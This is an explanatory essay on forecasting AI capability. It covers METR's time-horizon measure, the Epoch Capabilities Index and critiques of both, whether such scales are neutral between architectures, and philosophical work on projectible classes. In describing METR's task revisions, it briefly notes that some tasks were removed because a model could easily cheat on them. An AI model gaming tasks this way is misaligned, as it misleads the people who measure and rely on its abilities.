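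At 99%, the horizon in the example is 27 seconds. That figure is not very reliable, because models sometimes fail very easy tasks for no obvious reason, and the curve fits such failures badly. To test how much this matters, a METR researcher changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve was steeper without the easy failures and crossed 50% earlier. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

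The 50% time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an AI system works on them, and systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average across tasks, so a system's chance of success can be much higher on some than on others. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and got mixed results on the rest.

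### The trend over time

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's $h$ against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 212 days (about seven months) for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. This is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Extrapolating the trend, they expected models to become able to do month-long software tasks (167 working hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031. Growth has since sped up, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update.

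A straight line on a logarithmic plot can't continue forever, but METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the data show no slowdown yet. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. For example, Magee fitted an S-curve to Moore's original data and got a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 the real figure was around a billion.

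### GPT-2 and a 2026 agent on one line

The calculation uses the times humans take, passes and fails, and release dates, but not parameters, training objective or compute. So both GPT-2 and a 2026 agent that went through heavy reinforcement learning and works for hours in a scaffold get an $h$.

Putting them on the same line took extra work. METR's shortest tasks originally took people about a minute, and every model from before 2023 failed all of them. Failing every task shows only that a model's horizon is very short, so Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 smaller tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, such as completing one word of code. GPT-2 couldn't handle enough text at once to run in the scaffold. The team entered zeros for it on the longer tasks because the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero. Leaving these zeros out made almost no difference.

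They also checked whether the short tasks had distorted the trend. Using only the longer tasks and models from 2023 onwards, they got a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 for the full period. This is decent evidence that the earlier and later halves follow the same trend, although the later half includes few models.

Joining the two halves assumes that human time measures difficulty in the same way at two seconds and at ten hours. Across the tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rate. But even after allowing for human time, models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40, so human time leaves out something that models have in common.

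Several systems that were awkward to sort by structure are easy to sort by what they can do. Hybrid and diffusion models can attempt the tasks, and so can a team of agents, which counts as a single system whether or not its scaffold is part of the architecture. A continual learner is still hard to sort, because if it remembers earlier attempts, its pass rate over eight attempts is an average over eight slightly different systems. METR would have to choose between wiping its memory each time and letting it learn.

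### A scale without human time

Timing people is slow and expensive, and METR's tasks are nearly all about software. The research group Epoch AI builds a broader scale from test results that already exist. Its Epoch Capabilities Index borrows from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which fits the formula

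$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. If they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

The formula closely resembles METR's, with $D_b$ in place of $\ln t$. But METR knows $t$ before any AI system attempts the task, whereas Epoch has to infer difficulty and capability together from the scores. The two depend on each other, since a benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it and a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Epoch can estimate both because the same models are scored on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a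 fifth of the possible pairings, and they dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

The drawback is that the unit has no meaning by itself. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so someone has to choose the zero point. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

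Ho and colleagues put neither dates nor compute into the fit, yet the best models' capability rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 a year. They also compared their scale with METR's and found that

$$h \approx e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58} \text{ minutes},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85. For GPT-5 this gives about 180 minutes, against the 138 that METR first measured. A gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which means a doubling roughly every four months. That two such different methods agree this well suggests they are measuring much the same thing, at least for the language models of those years.

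One number can't describe every model perfectly. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their index value predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies optimize for different things.

### What it takes to belong

To belong to a functional class, a system has to be able to attempt the tasks, and it has to pass some and fail some, or the scale can't measure it. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any human, but it can't start on a software task, so it has no time horizon. A small, cheap model released in 2026 has one, although it will probably sit well below the trend line, which METR draws through leading models only. Systems on the same scale can still improve at very different rates, as capacitors and batteries did for decades.

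A system can also leave the class by becoming too good at the tasks. If it passes every task, no finite $h$ fits its results best, because a larger $h$ always fits better. Measurements become unreliable well before that point. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours could not be trusted with its task set, which contained no task longer than 30 hours. It has since built harder tasks.

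The imaginary 2027 model would therefore belong to the class only if someone had written long enough tasks and timed people doing them. For the 2025 paper, METR collected about 2,500 hours of human attempts. Timing three people on a single month-long task would take about 500 hours.

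## Checking whether a capability measure ignores how systems are built

METR's formula has no term for architecture, training objective or compute. A system's design can still affect its score through the choice of tasks, the software that lets the system attempt them, and the human completion times that set the scale. A capability measure is neutral between designs if systems that would do equally well on the work people care about get the same score, however they are built.

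An extra term in the formula makes this easier to check:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\,\theta + \gamma.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a system completes a task, $\alpha$ is the system's capability, $\theta$ is the task's difficulty and $\beta$ is the slope. The new term, $\gamma$, is a bonus or penalty that one kind of system gets on one kind of task because of how the system is built. If the measure is neutral, $\gamma$ is zero for every kind of system and task.

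If a design gets a bonus on only some of the tasks, the bonus shows up in the scores, because systems of that design beat their own average on those tasks. If it gets the same bonus on every task in the set, no analysis of the scores can separate $\gamma$ from $\alpha$. Suppose that training on automatically scored problems adds 1 to $\gamma$ on automatically scored tasks and nothing on other work. On a set made only of automatically scored tasks, the odds of success are 2.7 times as high and the time horizon is longer, although the system is no better at anything else. Finding the bonus requires testing the system on other kinds of tasks.

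### The software around the model

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute.

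METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold. The long-run trend therefore combines old estimates for these three with new estimates for later models.

This stitched trend has the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days. This is only weak evidence that the change of tasks made no difference, because both lines start from the same three points, and the earliest points strongly affect the slope. Among the models METR re-estimated, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-3 was not re-estimated, so nobody knows whether its horizon would have changed too.

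The change of platform was easier to check. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both platforms, and three of them on the new tasks with both. The horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
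| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts. The three Claude models showed no such advantage. On the new tasks, the differences were very small.

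The choice of platform has a modest effect on the trend. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 31 times GPT-4o's with Vivaria and 45 times with Inspect. The models came out about 18 months apart, so the doubling time between them is roughly 113 days with Vivaria and 102 days with Inspect.

But this compares two ways of running the same kind of system, a language model that calls tools. It can't show how much a diffusion model or a continual learner would lose in a scaffold designed for another kind of system. If the imaginary 2027 model needs its own scaffold, its time horizon will depend partly on how good that scaffold is.

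### Tasks that look like training exercises

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program scores them. Reinforcement learning also needs problems that a model can attempt many times for a score. Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the 2025 paper, discusses this overlap in a METR note on the measure's limits. Any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. To write gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance on real work, METR would in effect have to write more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which he calls hard.

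A model with a lot of this training may therefore gain more on METR's tasks than elsewhere. Epoch AI has a similar worry about its finding that progress on several capability measures sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. The tasks behind those measures were natural targets for reinforcement learning, and progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Some of the recent steepening of the trend could come from an increase in $\gamma$.

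The tasks differ from ordinary work in other ways too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists five that the 2025 paper names: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes are rarely costly, and nothing changes unless the system changes it. Kwa and his co-authors also rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. On the messier half, no model available then succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The low success rates may be partly due to length, if the messier tasks are also longer.

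His other objection concerns training data. About 34% of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's original set have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the task families that METR used, of which 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. A model that has read most of the internet may have seen some of these tasks or their solutions. A system that learned in some other way, like the brain-like one that Steven Byrnes expects, would not have had that help.

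### METR's November 2026 update

METR's latest update partly tests these worries. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that no program can score.

The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon at about a work week, citing The Information, but METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours, or about three and a half working days.

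Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. They designed no evaluation that METR's staff could use, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached METR's grade of "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

Newsroom America connects the gap to training. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check a solution immediately. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

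That fits a $\gamma$ that favours quickly checkable work. But judgment tasks could also be harder for every kind of AI system, which would mean a high $\theta$ and would not count against neutrality. To tell these explanations apart, METR would have to compare models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning to models trained with little, on both sorts of task. The update has so few judgment tasks that it is hard even to estimate how fast models are improving on them.

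There is also some evidence from everyday use. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its own employees give them than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam puts the 80% time horizon on such internal work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from METR's chart. If he is right about the growth, the mismatch affects the growth rate as well as the level, so dividing every horizon by a constant would not correct for it. He relies on a few months of figures that the companies chose to publish.

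### Other kinds of work

Time horizons can differ far more between domains than between scaffolds. When METR applied the same method to other fields, time horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, which requires reading a screen and clicking on things. Kwa attributes this to causes such as poor perception. He adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two hours on software but about two minutes on making coffee in the real world.

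A factor of 40 to 100 equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, a model's horizon on screens would be about two years behind its horizon on code, if both grew at the same rate.

Today's leading models learned mostly from text and had reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, so this order is expected. A system trained mainly on video or in robots might show the opposite order. The forecaster would then rank the two systems differently depending on the domain, and no single time horizon could describe both.

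In some fields, how long a task takes people isn't a good guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR found only a weak correlation between the two for understanding videos. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price ought to reflect the hours it takes, but it had no correlation with a model's success rate. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

### Minutes as a unit of difficulty

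Even for software tasks, a minute doesn't mean the same thing along the whole scale. METR assumes that a task gets harder by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They modelled difficulty as

$$\theta = f(\log_2 t) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect},$$

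where $t$ is the human time and $f$ is a curve that can bend but never falls. The family effect allows for similar tasks being easy or hard together, and the task effect allows for a task being easier or harder than its length suggests.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new model was better than the straight-line version at predicting results on task families it had not been fitted to, on all 12 scores calculated. For some systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new estimates fell outside METR's original error bars.

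The flat stretch may occur because extra minutes on short tasks reflect overhead more than the difficulty of the problem. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. When they rescaled each system's capability, $\alpha$, to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's straight line doesn't follow the bend, so its trend tracks capability well even where the horizons in minutes are inaccurate.

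Another of their results bears directly on neutrality. If success depended only on the system's capability and the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all passes or all failures. In their data, 83% were, so task length leaves out a lot about which tasks suit which systems.

All 26 systems in the study were language models, so $f$ describes how tasks get harder *for language models*. A differently built system could have a curve that is flat somewhere else, so the same time horizon would represent different abilities in the two kinds of system. There is also no reason to assume that the line stays straight past 30 hours, where the January task set ends.

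Some critics object to all capability scales. They argue that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, since a small increase in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for any claim that progress has doubled in speed. It matters much less for a forecast such as "by the end of 2028 some system will complete half of these month-long tasks", because anyone can check that by counting the completed tasks.

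### Who timed the long tasks

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and the rest were estimates. According to Faisal, the November update also relies mostly on estimates.

Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that if METR systematically misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If METR's times were right for short tasks but twice the true figure for tasks above eight hours, a model with a true horizon of 12 hours would appear to have one of about 24. The trend would then seem to speed up just when models reached the long tasks. Even without such an error, estimates of long horizons are imprecise. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

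Witkin thinks the human times are bad enough to invalidate the whole measure. METR used about three successful attempts per task, from people it found mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so most of them earned more by working slowly, although there were bonuses for speed. He also argues that the errors vary with task length, because specialists might do the long tasks much faster but could hardly speed up the very short ones. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower, and AI progress slower, than METR's chart suggests.

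In a note answering critics in general, Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster and that other reasonable conventions could shift horizons by more than a quarter. But he points out that METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would not change the doubling time much.

The measured range is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the longest are ten times too long, the true range is a factor of 1,000, or 10 doublings. A tenfold error is in the middle of the 5-to-18-fold gap that METR found between its contractors and the people who maintained its software. Each doubling would then have taken a third longer, a little over nine months instead of seven. That would push back the date for month-long tasks considerably, but the growth would still be exponential. Other errors work in the opposite direction.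 For example, METR leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" is therefore too strong, at least for the rate of progress on software tasks. His criticisms do more to weaken claims about what "humans" can do in five hours, because those claims depend on who the humans were. Kwa stands by the slope of the long-run trend and a rough date of 2030 for month-long tasks, but puts much less trust in any one model's horizon.

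Long tasks also have a problem that better timing can't fix. Most projects that take a person months or years may be collections of shorter tasks. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide up the debugging of one failing test, but they can split a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time. If long projects were entirely made up of shorter tasks, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size.

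She doubts that it will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But partial success would be enough to affect the measure. If a month-long task consists of four week-long parts, and a model has an even chance on each, it completes all four only about 6% of the time. A team of copies that checks each part and retries the failures could do far better, even though no copy is more capable individually. For tasks this long, the time horizon starts to depend on how the copies are organised, which is part of the system's design. Cunningham has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need, instead of the time one person needs.

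### Equal scores from different systems

A capability measure that ignores how systems are built can also hide something a forecaster needs to know. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. The data give each model's error in predicting the next token in a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, after pretraining but before any further training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

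The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such break, and neither does MCI, an index that METR uses in its November update. METR has suggested, though this is still a hypothesis, that the explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (summarised in Swedish in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model can get a high score because it predicts each token well or because it makes good use of a long chain of thought, and an index of final scores does not distinguish between the two.

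For forecasts of what systems will be able to do, a neutral measure should give the same score to two models that reach the same answer, even if one needs ten times as many tokens. This is a drawback for forecasts of cost, because the model that needs more tokens will usually cost more to run.

### A checklist for hidden assumptions about design

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions about any scale of this kind: whether the tasks are representative, whether one number per system and one per task are enough, whether the human times mean the same thing throughout, whether those times predict success, and whether equal steps on the scale are equally large. None of these questions is about design, but most of them test whether the scale is neutral between designs when a forecaster asks them separately for each kind of system. The following list combines these tests with the problems above.

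1. Did every system attempt the tasks through the same software? Run at least one system in two scaffolds. The difference is a minimum estimate of the error to expect when a new design needs a scaffold of its own.
2. Did anyone test the old systems again after the tasks changed? If not, fit the trend a second time without the old estimates.
3. Do the tasks have the same form as the training? Give the systems some work that people grade, or whose results take weeks to arrive, and see whether the ones with the most reinforcement learning lose their lead.
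4. Could a system have seen the answers? Use private tasks, or tasks written after its training ended.
5. Does the ranking hold in another domain? If a system leads on code and trails on images, it needs two scales.
6. Does one capability number fit each design? Fit the formula to all the systems together, then average the prediction errors for each design on each type of task. An average far from zero is a sign of $\gamma$.
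7. Does human time predict difficulty in the same way for each design? Fit the curve $f$ separately for each. This takes several systems of the new design, so for the first one it may be impossible.
8. How many human times did somebody actually measure, at the lengths that the forecast is about? An average over the whole task set can hide a shortage at the long end.
9. Can a team divide the tasks? Compare one copy of a system with several copies that use the same total compute.
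10. What did each system spend to get its score? Record tokens, price and running time next to it.

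## What makes a class support prediction

A capability scale could pass every check on that list and still be only a good record of past systems. Forecasting also requires a reason to expect the next system to fit the same pattern. Philosophers have looked for such a reason using examples like emeralds, jade and wax. Economists had to look for one when governments began to base policy on trends that economists had fitted to past data.

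### Green and grue

A property is projectible when finding it in observed members of a class gives some reason to expect it in the next member. Greenness is projectible for emeralds, because the more green ones people dig up, the more reason there is to expect the next to be green. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the observations alone can't justify this expectation. He invented the word "grue" for an emerald that is green and examined before some future time $T$, or blue and not examined before $T$. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after $T$.

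The same construction works on a trend. If time horizons have doubled every 131 days so far, they have also followed the rule "every 131 days until the end of 2027, and every 400 days after that". This sort of rule is contrived for emeralds, but it might be true for AI, because the money or electricity for larger training runs could run short at some date.

Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have projected "green" many times and "grue" hardly ever. This doesn't help AI forecasters much, because the transformer dates from 2017 and the time horizon from 2025, and neither has much of a history in successful predictions.

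In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Ned Block (1996) repeats an example from Donald Davidson. Call something an "emerire" if it is an emerald discovered before $T$ or a sapphire discovered later. Emerires are a silly class, yet "all emerires are grue" is a good bet, since emeralds are green and sapphires are blue. So whether a class is projectible depends on the property one wants to project. "The leading AI system of the day" is a similar class, since it is a transformer up to some date and perhaps something else afterwards. It can still serve as a reference class, but a forecaster who uses it needs a separate reason to think the property holds on both sides of the date.

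### Jade

The case against the functional criterion comes from a debate about minds. Many philosophers think quite different physical states can play the role of a mental state such as pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the examples of brain states in mammals and electronic states in a suitably programmed computer. A time horizon is the same sort of functional property, because systems built quite differently could have the same one.

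Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, compares properties that have several different physical bases to jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. If people had seen millions of jade samples, all of them green, and then found from the records that every sample was jadeite, they would have as much evidence as before that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite.

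Kim also explains why a shared name can't solve this problem. If observing green jadeite confirmed "everything that is jadeite or nephrite is green", it would also confirm that nephrite is green, and the same method could confirm any claim at all. Block uses a hypothetical medical example in which records show that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. All of them also belong to the class of people with arthritis or lupus, but the records don't support the conclusion that ibuprofen helps against lupus.

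METR's trend has a similar problem. The class is "systems with a time horizon", but the records come from language models and, as far as outsiders know, almost entirely from transformers. Using them to predict the imaginary 2027 model with a new architecture is like using samples of jadeite to predict the properties of nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

Any class can be split in two, but Kim argues that a split undermines prediction only when the two groups differ in the respects that matter. Jadeite and nephrite differ in this way. African and non-African emeralds don't, so we can draw conclusions about one group from the other. Chemists can judge this with confidence because a mineral's structure explains its hardness, colour and other properties. AI researchers have nothing as good as chemistry for telling when two networks are alike in the respects that matter for a forecast. Comparing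 how fast error falls with compute in small training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM and the transformer, is about the closest they have come.

A forecaster can put Kim's point into numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that a prediction holds for one more transformer, $q$ the chance that it holds for a design with nothing relevant in common with transformers, and $s$ the chance that the new design does share what matters. Then the chance that the prediction holds for the new design is

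$$P = s\,p + (1 - s)\,q.$$

A long record of one design can't make up for not knowing whether the next design resembles it. Let $s$ be the probability that the next system resembles today's transformers, $p$ the probability that a prediction holds if it does, and $q$ the probability that the prediction holds if it doesn't. The overall probability that the prediction holds is then $P = sp + (1-s)q$. With the invented values $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.4$ and $s = 0.5$, $P$ is 0.65. If a hundred more transformers raise $p$ to 0.99, $P$ rises only to about 0.70. An experiment that raised $s$ to 0.8 would instead raise $P$ to 0.80 with no new transformers.

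A record that covers more kinds of things better supports predictions about a new kind. If the jade collection had contained jadeite, nephrite and four other green minerals, it would be much less risky to extend the prediction to a seventh. Koh and Magee's century of computing machines covers several kinds of machine. METR's record covers at most two kinds of model, if those with heavy reinforcement learning count as different from those without, and the trend steepened at about the point where the second kind began.

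Kim goes beyond a warning about sampling and argues that psychological laws hold because of the physical mechanisms underneath them. "Sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety" may be a law for humans because of how human brains are wired, and Martians with different wiring might not obey it. He concludes that there is no single science of pain, only separate sciences of human pain, reptile pain and so on. By the same reasoning, we could make forecasts about transformers or about diffusion models, but not about AI in general.

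### What developers select for

Block thinks this goes too far. He agrees that some properties don't carry over. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both cause sleep, and if secobarbital turned out to cause cancer, that would be only a very weak reason to suspect that diazepam does too. But he points to two forces that make things with the same function resemble each other in other ways.

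The laws of nature limit how anyone can build a thing that does a certain job. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Selection, whether by evolution, learning or deliberate design, also shapes how such a thing is built. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each time they had to get light onto a sensitive surface without scrambling the image.

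He therefore separates properties produced by selection and natural limits from those that come from peculiarities of how something is built. As an example of a peculiarity, US Air Force dentists in the Second World War found that when pilots' sinuses expanded in unpressurized planes, some pilots felt the pain of old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Evolution can hardly have favoured this, so there is little reason to expect it in a creature with a different nervous system.

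As a contrasting case, Block cites the psychologist Roger Shepard's finding about how animals generalize. An animal that has learned to respond to one thing also responds to similar things, with a probability that falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space". The curve fits pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given a few simple assumptions about the animal's needs. Block would expect to find it in the next evolved creature we study, and even in a general-purpose artificial one.

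AI developers select strongly for what their systems can do. They train models on tasks that a program can score, drop training methods that don't raise the scores, and have little reason to release a model that does worse than its predecessor at the same price. If a company tries a new architecture and finds it weaker than the transformer at coding, it will probably keep the transformer and never release the new design. So if a new design does replace the transformer in a company's best product, we have reason to expect a certain level of coding ability from it, regardless of how it works.

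The same argument gives much less support to a forecast of the rate of improvement. A company can see on release day how good a model is, but it can only guess how fast the model's successors will improve. Batteries, flywheels and capacitors all store energy, but they have improved at very different rates.

Developers also select for some abilities and not for others that a forecaster may care about. Block remarks that there are "no deep scientific laws of pens". Pens share many features, such as not dissolving in ink, but only those that somebody needed them to have. If developers select for checkable coding tasks, then skill at those tasks should carry over to the next design. Good judgment about which project to start will carry over only if checkable coding happens to require it. METR's November 2026 update reports a gap between the two sorts of work, which suggests that checkable coding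 requires such judgment only partly, if at all.

If developers optimize more strongly for tasks like METR's, METR's trend is more likely to continue after a change of architecture, but it becomes less useful for predicting performance on other kinds of tasks. Outsiders mostly have to guess how strong this optimization is.

Some evidence from inside neural networks supports Block's distinction. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined a simple component of transformers, the attention head that attends mainly to the previous token. Such a head helps predict the next token, so training should favour it in any model, but its position within a layer is arbitrary. The study used Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine copies of each size trained from different random seeds.

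The head appeared in all of them at nearly the same time, after about a thousand training steps (2 billion tokens), less than 1% of the training. A single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation across all four sizes. The head's position varied more, especially between sizes. So the head, which is useful, carried over from model to model much more reliably than its position, which is arbitrary. All these models had the same architecture and training data, though, so the experiment can't show whether the head would appear in a different kind of network with the same job.

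Block also cautions that it is easy to invent a story about why evolution would favour a trait, and that for most traits nobody knows whether evolution selected them or they came along as by-products. The same goes for AI. A model's habit of writing long, careful plans might have been rewarded in training or might be an accident of the text it learned from, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts for the next model.

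Block concludes that classes are better or worse for projecting particular sorts of property from some members to others, and he rejects the yes-or-no question of whether a class is a real kind. Even for jade, he would count a million green jadeite samples as a slight reason to expect green nephrite, because there can't be that many ways to make a stone that looks and carves like jade.

### Facts that license a forecast

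If a class supports prediction for some properties and not others, a forecaster needs some way to tell in a given case. Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that no general formula can settle this. One might infer that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, or that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but only the first is safe enough for chemistry textbooks.

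The difference comes from the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the fact that justifies an inference its material postulate, and he thinks every sound inference of this kind has one, even if the person making it doesn't know what it is. Even the postulate about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points.

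For AI, this means writing down the fact that justifies the extrapolation. The Chinchilla law rests on the fact that when transformers learn to predict the next token, their error falls with size and data at steady exponents. METR's trend must rest on something like three facts: companies keep using more compute, they keep selecting for the kind of task that METR uses, and their designs keep turning compute into longer tasks at a similar rate. The third is about how the systems work, so a forecaster who classifies systems only by capability still relies on an assumption about structure.

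Norton's survey of inductive methods also describes the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass if it were false. For example, twenty more transformers on METR's trend line would not test the hypothesis that the trend will survive a change of architecture, since they would land there whether or not the hypothesis is true. One strong hybrid model on the line would be a modest test. Three generations of hybrids that kept to the old doubling time would be a fairly severe one.

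Some philosophers object that people know the licensing facts only by induction, so Norton has moved the problem without solving it. This matters less to a forecaster, who needs facts that are better established than her forecast, not an ultimate foundation. For example, she may be able to rely on the claim that companies will keep increasing compute through next year, because anyone can check chip orders and data centres under construction. She can't rely in the same way on the claim that the increases will continue through 2035, so a forecast for 2035 that depends on that claim is at least as uncertain as the claim.

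### Knowing a system before anyone builds it

Checking whether a future system works like present ones is harder than it looks, as the philosopher Daniel Steel explains in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He calls the difficulty the "extrapolator's circle", a name Trott quotes in a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. People extrapolate from rats to humans because they can't run the experiment on humans. To justify this, they must know that humans resemble rats in the relevant ways. But if they knew the relevant causes in humans that well, they wouldn't need the rats.

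Steel thinks that scientists can sometimes avoid the circle by comparing only a few points of the causal chain. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers couldn't feed them to people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans break them down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second only mice detoxified the poison very effectively. Human cells in a dish also developed a telltale kind of mutation that appears in poisoned rats. Rats were therefore the better model for humans. The method works best at a late stage that every earlier effect must pass through, because a match there makes earlier differences unimportant.

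Such a stage is hard to find in AI. Architecture, data and pretraining compute all affect error on the next token, so it looks like a candidate, but reinforcement learning raises ability without acting through that error. The recent sharp fall in next-token error at OpenAI, for instance, came with no matching break in the capability indices.

A harder problem is that the 2027 model doesn't exist yet. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes explaining an effect that has occurred in the target from predicting one that hasn't. Steel's method helped with aflatoxins because people had already eaten the poison and some had liver cancer. Khosrowi contrasts this with a programme that hands out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work in one region because people hang them over their beds, but people in another region may use them for fishing. Researchers can't check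 this in the second region's statistics if nobody there has ever received a net.

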